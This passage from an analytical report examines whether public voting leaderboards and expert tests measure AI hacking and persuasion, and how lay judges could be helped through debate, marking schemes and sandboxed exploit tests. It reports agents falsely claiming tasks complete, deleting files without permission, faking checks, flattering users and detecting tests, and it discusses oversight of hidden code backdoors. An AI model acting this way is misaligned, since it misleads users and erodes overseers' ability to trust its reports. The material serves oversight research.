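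Small differences in reliability grow over a long task. Suppose one model completes each step of an attack 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. In a chat about one step, hardly any voter would notice the difference. Over 32 steps, the first model finishes 72% of its attempts (0.99³²) and the second 38% (0.97³²). Real agents can reduce this effect by retrying a failed step, but only if they notice that it failed.

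AISI's results for open-weight models fit this explanation. On its 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind closed models on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also notes that a model may stall because it cannot hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan.

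Refusals can lead voters to rate the more capable model lower. Suppose that model A writes better exploits than model B, and that voters choose A's exploit over B's 70% of the time when both models try. A's safeguards make it refuse 60% of such requests, and voters choose A only 10% of the time when it refuses. A's overall share is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%, so A would be rated 115 points below B on exploit prompts.

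The wording of a request affects how often a model refuses it. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, the model refused most of them. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same skills without the stated malicious purpose. A voter who asks bluntly for malware would therefore form a different impression of the model than one who asks for help with a practice challenge.

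Votes measure how models perform with their safeguards on. This is useful to customers, but it makes a cautious developer's models look less capable of dangerous work than they are. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and a closed model's developer can switch them off.

Finally, the public cannot vote on a model that its developer withholds. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026. AISI found that it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI tested a newer version that finished in six of ten. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI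 tests*). Arena's changelog lists no Mythos model joining its boards between late April and late October.

The AI Index took its ratings in March. Within weeks, the American model best at hacking was Mythos Preview, which did not appear on the leaderboard. CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind also excluded Mythos Preview, because it compared V4 Pro only with publicly released models. The estimated gap would presumably have been larger with Mythos Preview included. But a public voting site can rank only models that developers let people use, whereas a government institute can ask a developer for access to a withheld model, as AISI did.

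### Whether votes pointed in the right direction

Voters overrated Chinese models relative to CAISI's tests, and so did DeepSeek in its technical report on V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

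Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, similarly placed its model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%. A task benchmark can therefore overstate a model's ability as much as a vote does if the developer chooses the tasks. Tests the developer has never seen are less likely to do this, and whether the developer has seen a test may matter more than whether people or programs score it.

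Hacking is not always the weak point of Chinese models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than in overall capability.

Hacking benchmarks also rank models differently from one another. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%). Even a perfect measure of the skill tested by one benchmark would put these two models in the wrong order for the other, so some of the disagreement between votes and any single test comes from the choice of test.

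Votes and expert tests agreed on several broad differences between models. When Arena launched its agent board in June 2026, it scored GPT-5.5 at 10.7%, Opus 4.6 at 8.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at −1.9%. CAISI's overall results put the three in the same order. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on Arena's frontend board and on two expert tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in The Last Ones.

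Voters and expert tests agree less closely on GLM-5.2 and the American model Opus 4.8. In June, Arena (2026) ranked GLM-5.2 tenth on the agent board and described it as "closely matching" Opus 4.8 without extended thinking. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.8 led by 9 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 17 on ExploitBench and 19 on PortBench, while GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond. CAISI may have tested Opus 4.8 with more thinking than Arena did, which would explain some of the difference.

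Votes and tests also both showed open-weight models catching up with closed ones, at least in 2026. AISI estimated that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models in hacking. For V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, released in spring and summer 2026, the gap was four to seven months. On Arena's text board, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 49 points in March 2026. By September the lead was 31 points or less, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash had 1,475 and Fable 5 had 1,506.

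They would have learned much less about how far behind those models still were. Even a lag measured in months can mislead, because it gives the age of the closed model that the open one has matched, and closed models may have improved a great deal since then. K3, released in July 2026, got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. During those five months, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Although K3 lagged by only about five months, the best American models were more than eleven steps ahead of it.

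## Persuasion and flattery, the capabilities that votes do reward

Persuasion is dangerous because of how people respond to what a model writes, and a vote is one such response. If a chatbot can win people over when it is wrong, the votes it receives may show this more directly than a test scored by a program. Votes are at best indirect evidence of hacking skill, because hardly any voter sees a model hack anything.

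### Being right, agreeing and changing minds

Suppose a tenant tells two chatbots that landlords may never keep any part of a deposit, which is false where the tenant lives. Model A agrees warmly, and model B explains the law. The tenant's vote records which answer won but not why. If they vote for A, they may have enjoyed hearing that they were right, or A may have convinced them with an invented legal argument. If they vote for B, they may know the law, or B may have argued better.

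Researchers call excessive agreement or praise sycophancy. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does. A model can flatter users without changing their opinions, but to persuade them it often has to contradict them, which may lose it votes. Votes are therefore direct evidence of a model's ability to please people, but weaker evidence of its ability to change their minds.

### Agreement in preference data

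In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd workers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and used the labels to predict the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

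In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts that stated 266 common misconceptions. Five crowd workers, who could not look anything up, compared each pair of answers, one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the mistake and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The workers had not written the prompts, so they probably didn't choose false answers to have their own views confirmed. The false answers had probably persuaded some of them.

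Arena's votes show a modest preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score how far each answer in 12,759 Arena comparisons went along with the user's claims. The winning answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. If agreement caused those wins, a model that was always the more agreeable one would gain about 63 rating points.

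Much of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable response won 14.2 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. But the gap was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, where a good adviser would push back. In a separate collection of comparisons by people in five countries, the less agreeable response to such claims won 2.3 points more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that those annotators may have been thinking more about values, while Arena's voters picked what they personally liked.

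### A ChatGPT update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this change and others together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

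Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and got good results from their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the users' approval, and it released the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

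This is a clear case of preference data making a model look better when its developer judged that it had become worse. It also shows that experts can notice a problem without being able to name it, since several of the testers had complained about tone and style.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants imagined a personal conflict or discussed a real one, and received replies that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. They rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. These replies also made them 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A warmer writing style made no significant difference to either judgment.

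People liked the flattering replies, which also persuaded them to change their opinion of their own conduct. But each participant saw only one kind of reply. A voter who sees endorsement and criticism side by side might notice the flattery, or might choose the endorsement.

More flattery does not always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed political topics with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.64 lower for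 satisfaction. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already very agreeable.

The ratings did not match the versions' effect on opinions. Participants changed their opinion in 36% of discussions with the objective version and 39% of those with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that could be due to chance. A vote between the two would probably have favoured the sycophantic version without showing that it was more persuasive. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone, because their instructions changed both.

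### Experiments on political persuasion

Persuasion experiments measure opinion change, which votes don't record, by asking people for their opinions before or after a conversation and comparing them with a control group. In the largest such experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models, most of them instructed to persuade. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.6 points more opinion change on a 100-point scale.

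Post-training, in which developers shape how a model answers, could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower. Persuasive models made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. The inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Voters who like detailed answers but cannot check them could easily reward models for making many claims, even when more of them are wrong.

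Training on preferences does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested a small model's political arguments on 835 people. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, though with about 170 people per group the experiment could have missed a small gain. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation did not make their models more persuasive, but using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies did.

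No published study seems to have compared Arena ratings with measured persuasiveness, but a rough comparison is possible. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for the position it argued by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Gemini 3 Pro's Arena rating was 1,501 when it came out, and GPT-5's was about 1,442. At those ratings, voters would choose Gemini over GPT-5 about 58% of the time, yet Gemini was no more persuasive in the experiment.

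That is weak evidence against a close link, because the two persuasion scores are well within each other's margins of error and the ratings come from different months. Four models are also too few, since even a perfect match between the two rankings would happen by chance one time in 24. And these models had instructions to persuade, whereas models on Arena answer whatever the voter asks.

A larger comparison would probably find some correlation between ratings and persuasiveness, but it would be hard to interpret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which more capable models, especially reasoning models, were better at changing people's opinions. Ratings also rise with general capability, so the two would correlate even if voters never rewarded persuasiveness.

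### Whether ratings came to measure persuasiveness

Landgrebe and Smith believe that preference leaderboards already measure persuasiveness. One possible sign of this is that ratings rose faster than expected in 2025. The table compares three models' ratings with those expected from their release dates, based on the straight line that Pimpale and colleagues had fitted to earlier models.

| Model | Expected rating | Actual rating | Difference |
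|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,384 | 1,455 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,375 | 1,418 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1,406 | 1,442 | 36 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 also did badly on Spiral-Bench, which tests whether chatbots reinforce users' delusions. If developers trained these models to please people, that could explain both results. But a chatbot reinforces a delusion by agreeing with what the user already believes, so the test is better evidence of flattery than of persuasion. Two models are also a small and possibly selective sample.

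There are at least three other explanations. The first is that the models really were better. The three models are all reasoning models, unlike most of the models used to fit the trend line. The best scores on Cybench and RE-Bench, which don't rely on votes, also beat the forecasts based on that line, though the best score on SWE-bench Verified fell short of the high forecast.

The line may also have been wrong, since it came from only a few leading models. If the true trend curved slightly, every later model would look surprisingly good. Apparently no leading model of mid-2025 fell below the line, which is what such an error would produce.

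Finally, Arena appears to have changed its method after the researchers fitted the line, which may have shifted the whole scale. But a shift would raise every model's rating equally, so it cannot explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its expected rating by 28 points more than R1 did and by 35 more than GPT-5 did. Ordinary variation between models could explain those gaps, as could layout or a developer's choice of the most popular of several private variants.

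Voters may have especially liked something about the Gemini 2.5 family, since Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked well above the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro on the French voting site, even with style control. The appeal could be flattery, but neither site's ratings can confirm that. Better models and an unreliable trend line seem enough to explain most of the rise, and the case for persuasiveness remains unproven.

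### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers need votes on answers they know to be right or wrong. Participants could first say what they believe about a factual question, then choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. One of the two would always match the participant's belief, whether that belief was right or wrong.

Suppose that 80% of the first group and 55% of the second choose the correct answer. On Arena's scale, those shares correspond to leads of 241 and 35 points. If the effects of correctness and agreement add up, correctness contributes 138 points, the average of the two leads, and agreement contributes 103, half the difference between them. People who start out right may also know more, which would exaggerate the effect of agreement. A third group with no opinion on the question, like the crowd workers who judged the misconceptions,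 would help check for this.

Participants would then state their beliefs again. A wrong answer has flattered people if it wins votes only from those who already believed it, and has persuaded people if it also changes the minds of those who had been right. Researchers could randomize the tone while keeping the claims fixed, which would address the problem Naveed and Fain faced. Repeating the experiment with answers from a dozen models of about the same age would show whether their Arena ratings most closely follow correctness, agreement or persuasion.

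### Persuasion in developers' risk frameworks

Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they track. OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the month of the GPT-4o update, and said it would handle the risk through other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers should assess.

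The evidence behind such assessments is still narrow. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that most experiments have concerned public policy and used participants from the United States and Britain. A model's ability to shift opinions on the minimum wage may not predict its ability to talk someone into a fraudulent investment.

Developers have mostly covered flattery in their ordinary behaviour checks instead. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

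## Asking non-experts different questions

In OpenAI's trials of the GPT-4o update, users truthfully reported that they liked the new model, but nobody had asked them whether it flattered them. People who cannot judge an answer may still be able to report something useful about it if they get a suitable question or enough help. Researchers have tried several ways of providing these, mostly with reading passages, legal documents or office work, so it isn't obvious what their results mean for hacking.

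A hard case is a judge who has never programmed choosing between two agents' exploits for the same program. Agent A's exploit works, but A describes it in two terse lines. Agent B's exploit fails, but B explains it clearly and says that it tested the exploit.

### Signals from real work

Arena opened a leaderboard for agents in June 2026. A user gives a whole job, such as building a website, to a single agent that can run commands, search the web and write files. Arena picks the model at random and does not reveal its name. Arena calculated the first ranking from five signals.

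| Signal | What Arena records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | User |
| Praise against complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Recovery from command errors | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails through its own mistake | Computer |
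| Invented tools | Whether the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist | Computer |

For each signal, Arena estimates a model's net effect:

net effect = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

Suppose users confirm success on 70% of tasks with model X, 60% with Y and 50% with Z. The average is 60%, so the net effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. Arena then averages each model's net effects across the signals. The comparison is fair because Arena assigns the models at random. If users chose for themselves, people with the hardest tasks might pick the strongest model and make it look worse than it is.

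Net effects are relative, as ratings are. If a fourth model were added at 80%, the average would rise to 65%, and the net effects of X, Y and Z would each fall by five points even though the models hadn't changed. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 at +9.78%. These figures show how the two compare with the other models on the board, but not what either can do.

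Agent sessions are much closer to research engineering than chats are. In one week, users set 160,480 tasks, about a quarter of which involved writing or debugging code, and the average session used tools about 16 times. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, the median task with Claude Fable 5.2 took an hour and cost $33.11, compared with seven cents for a typical software prompt to Opus 4.6 in chat. Agent sessions therefore give some support to premise 4, that the prompts cover the relevant skills, although few of these tasks are likely to involve exploits.

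Users can report some signals accurately even when they cannot check the work. They know whether they are pleased, and if they asked for a button to be moved, they can see whether it moved. Their approval of a finished task is less reliable, because someone who approves a statistical analysis may know only that it arrived and looks complete.

Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Suppose one model finishes 60% of its tasks and reports failure on the rest, while another finishes 50% and reports success every time. If users believe 60% of the false reports, they will confirm success on 60% of the first model's tasks and 80% of the second's (50% + 50% × 60%). Random assignment does not correct this error, because the bluffing comes from the model.

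Arena has since changed several signals. According to Arena's changelog, steerability originally measured only how a model responded to a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Since 30 September it has covered every turn that Arena can judge, and a model scores better if it needs fewer corrections. This is an improvement when users notice the mistakes, but a model may get credit for errors they miss.

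The computer's signals avoid this problem, but they measure how smoothly the work went, and a script can run without an error message and still give the wrong answer. In October Arena began using an AI judge to identify failed commands, because its simple rules had misclassified some correct tests as failures. It also started counting failures per command, so that models with no failures would get credit. According to Arena's guide, by 18 November the index had four equally weighted signals and no longer included invented tools.

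The choice of signals affects the ranking. Fable 5.2 led the November coding index by 107 points but came second on task completion (previously called confirmed success), eight points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Kimi K3 had earlier ranked first for confirmed success but only fourth for praise.

In the exploit case, the lay user would probably approve B's work. The computer's signals might not help either, since an exploit can fail to break into a program without producing a command error.

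### Comparing what agents claim with what they did

B's statement that it tested the exploit is easier to check than the exploit itself, because looking for the test in a log of B's commands takes much less knowledge than judging whether the exploit should work.

Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to measure failures of this kind. It covers "deceptive completion", where an agent says it has finished a task when it hasn't. It also covers actions that go beyond what the user allowed and false claims about what the user said. The first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, but Arena reported that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have done checks they hadn't done.

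Real sessions have an advantage over staged tests because they give a model fewer signs of a test, as when an ordinary user asks it to tidy up a spreadsheet. In a funding announcement quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested.

B would score lower on the index if it had never run the test, but the index would not help if B had run a worthless test and described it accurately. The index also measures honesty and restraint, so a model could score very well whether it is excellent or hopeless at hacking.

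Arena used AI models instead of users to judge how other models responded to dangerous requests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), describes the agent safety leaderboard that Arena released on 3 December. Arena selected 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox with no internet connection. The judges found that the models helped in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

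Asking five times raised the average to 28.8%. If every run had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵), so the models must mostly have refused the same requests each time. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. These results concern willingness to help, and a model that refuses every cyberattack may still be the best at carrying one out.

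### Choosing the prompts or the voters

Arena can also keep the ordinary vote and count only the votes on certain prompts. In LMArena's data from December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts, but Opus 4.5 led by 105 points on the site's expert prompts. Grok's expected share of the votes between them was therefore 50.7% on general prompts and about 35% on expert prompts.

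Most changes were smaller. Compared with their general ratings, the ratings on expert prompts were typically 15 points higher for models trained to reason at length and 9 points lower for the others, among 139 models. Versions of GPT-4o lost 29 to 39 points. This could mean that GPT-4o appealed to general users more than its ability justified, but other models of its generation also did worse on expert prompts.

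However, the expert board selects prompts and not voters, so it would not make the lay judge of the two exploits any better informed.

*SciArena* (2025) also selects the voters. Researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, read two long answers with citations and vote for one. The first release contained more than 13,000 votes from 102 researchers, and two researchers who judged the same pair agreed about 82% of the time. Most such questions have no answer key, so the agreement could partly reflect shared taste in summaries.

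Scale Labs, which runs a voting site called SEAL Showdown, sorts users into 12 professions based on the most recent job title on their résumés. This gives more information about voters than their prompts do, but the categories are so broad that one would probably include both exploit developers and people who build online shops.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) goes furthest in matching judges to the work. It has tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals in the same occupation compare an AI model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI noted that Claude was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Good layout is part of many office jobs, so the professionals were not necessarily wrong to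 reward it, but a ranking by professionals can still put the more accurate model second.

Expert judgment is slow and expensive. Each comparison in *GDPval* took more than an hour on average. For JudgmentBench, a set of 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues used about 242 hours of lawyers' time, which they valued at $48,500. This yielded judgments of documents from only one AI model, at three levels of quality.

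*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a cheaper AI judge in place of professionals on *GDPval* tasks. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), about as often as *GDPval*'s experts agreed with one another. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

Competent voters are worth the expense for exploits because you need so few of them. When a tenth of voters could tell a working exploit from a broken one and the rest guessed, detecting the better model took about 600 votes on exploit prompts. If every voter could tell, and 90% of them chose A, about six votes would be enough. Six security researchers working an hour each would cost $750 at $125 an hour, the lower of the two rates in Yang and colleagues' estimate. They would probably spend much of that hour running the exploits.

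### Helping the judge

Even experts will be of limited use if AI models start producing work that no human can judge unaided. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to prepare for this, now called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers from the model, using any AI help they like but no help from the experts. Researchers then compare those answers with the experts' answers to see how well the method worked.

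Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in 2022. People answered exam questions and questions about long passages while chatting with an unreliable AI model. They did better than they had without the model and better than the model alone, so they must have caught some of its mistakes.

In debate, two advisers argue for different answers before a judge, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. Debate would let non-experts see how each side answers objections, which is a kind of evidence in Goldman's novice problem that Arena's voters lack.

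Julian Michael and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with skilled human debaters, who had read a story that the judges had not. Judges picked the correct answer to a question about the story 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultations. Debate had no clear advantage when GPT-4 argued in place of the humans.

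In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters had a much larger effect on similar questions. Human judges were right 60% of the time with neither the passage nor a debate, and 88% after a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, presumably because the extra skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on comparable reading questions, a model that became more persuasive misled people more often, but there was no opposing debater to point out what it had left out or invented.

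Debate has not reliably helped judges in other experiments. In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges written arguments for both the right and the wrong answer, then added rebuttals. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals made the judges more accurate. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but debate was clearly better than no adviser only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results on other tasks, such as mathematics and programming, were mixed.

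The lack of a text matters because quotations give judges something they can check. Khan and colleagues had a program mark each quotation as genuine if it appeared in the passage, so the judge could rely on it without reading the rest. In a debate over the exploits, A might object that B's input never reaches the faulty line of code. B could deny this in equally technical language, and the lay judge would have no quotation to help decide who was right.

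More recent results are encouraging for disputes about facts. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people with strong prior views judged claims about COVID-19, and debate made them about ten percentage points more accurate than a single AI adviser did. The improvement was smaller among people who started out sceptical of the scientific consensus.

Code looks harder to oversee. Joshua Engels and colleagues, also in 2025, had AI models oversee other models rated 400 points higher on a scale of general ability. The overseers succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% when they had to find a back door hidden in code. No people took part, so a lay judge with AI help might do better or worse.

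AI advisers can be biased too. Arena found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. If B judged its own exploit, or advised the person judging it, that bias would make the wrong verdict more likely.

An AI helper may be most useful when it tests something for the judge. Arena's *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, published in November 2026, has agents assess an application by using it. When Arena trained a model with this feedback alone, the model gained 50 points on Arena's scale. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded applications that worked better, which is further evidence that they can judge software they can use.

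### Marking schemes and comparisons

JudgmentBench separates who judges from how they judge. Its 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. When their judgments were pooled, comparing documents in pairs recovered the intended order of quality much better than scoring them with legal experts' marking schemes.

Individual judgments were much less accurate. A lawyer comparing two documents chose the better one 66.9% of the time, while scores from the marking schemes ranked the better one higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling judgments widens this gap. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 people vote independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time when each person is right 66.9% of the time, and about 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time.

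The marking schemes gave a better and a worse document the same score on about three-quarters of their criteria.

The better documents also tended to be longer. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would choose the better document about 55.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the marking schemes did. This adjustment may remove too much, since a legal memo that covers more exceptions has to be longer and may be better because it covers them.

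The experiment had no lay judges, so it does not show whether a marking scheme would help them. Some criteria plainly would not. The judge in the exploit case, for example, could give B a point for "explains the flaw" but would have to guess whether to give one for "provides a working exploit". A useful scheme would need an item the judge could observe, such as whether the flawed program reveals a secret when someone runs the exploit against it.

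### Running the exploit

A security researcher can build a test for that item once and let anyone use it. The researcher puts a random string of 16 hexadecimal characters in a file that only a successful attacker could read. The test starts a fresh copy of the flawed program on an isolated machine, runs A's exploit and compares its output with the string. It then repeats the attempt on a repaired copy, and tests B's exploit on both versions in the same way.

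| Exploit | Flawed program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct string | No string |
| B | No string | No string |

The lay judge can now see that A's exploit worked and B's did not, and adding more voters would not help. The odds against A guessing the string by luck are about 18 quintillion to one. A also did not find the string in the repaired copy. If it had, it might have got in through a mistake in the test, such as a password left in the wrong folder.

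Benchmarks apply the same idea to many flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's V8 on which Kimi K3 scored 32% in July 2026. Experts would have to build a harder test to compare later models with GPT-6 Astra.

Testing exploits on an isolated copy removes the need to judge each one, but experts still have to judge the test itself, including what a success means for a defended network.

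Some technical work cannot be checked this way. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index 방법론* describes an index that combines three benchmarks. In two of them, programs or test suites check the results of 113 long software tasks and 66 command-line tasks. The third has 124 questions about existing code, which models answer in their own words, and running an answer would not show whether it is correct.

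Research plans can take months to test, and the result may not hold for a larger model. In security, a working exploit proves that a program has a flaw, but any number of failed attempts can't prove that it is safe. If A and B disagreed about whether any flaws remained, and neither could produce an exploit, the lay judge would again have only their explanations to rely on.
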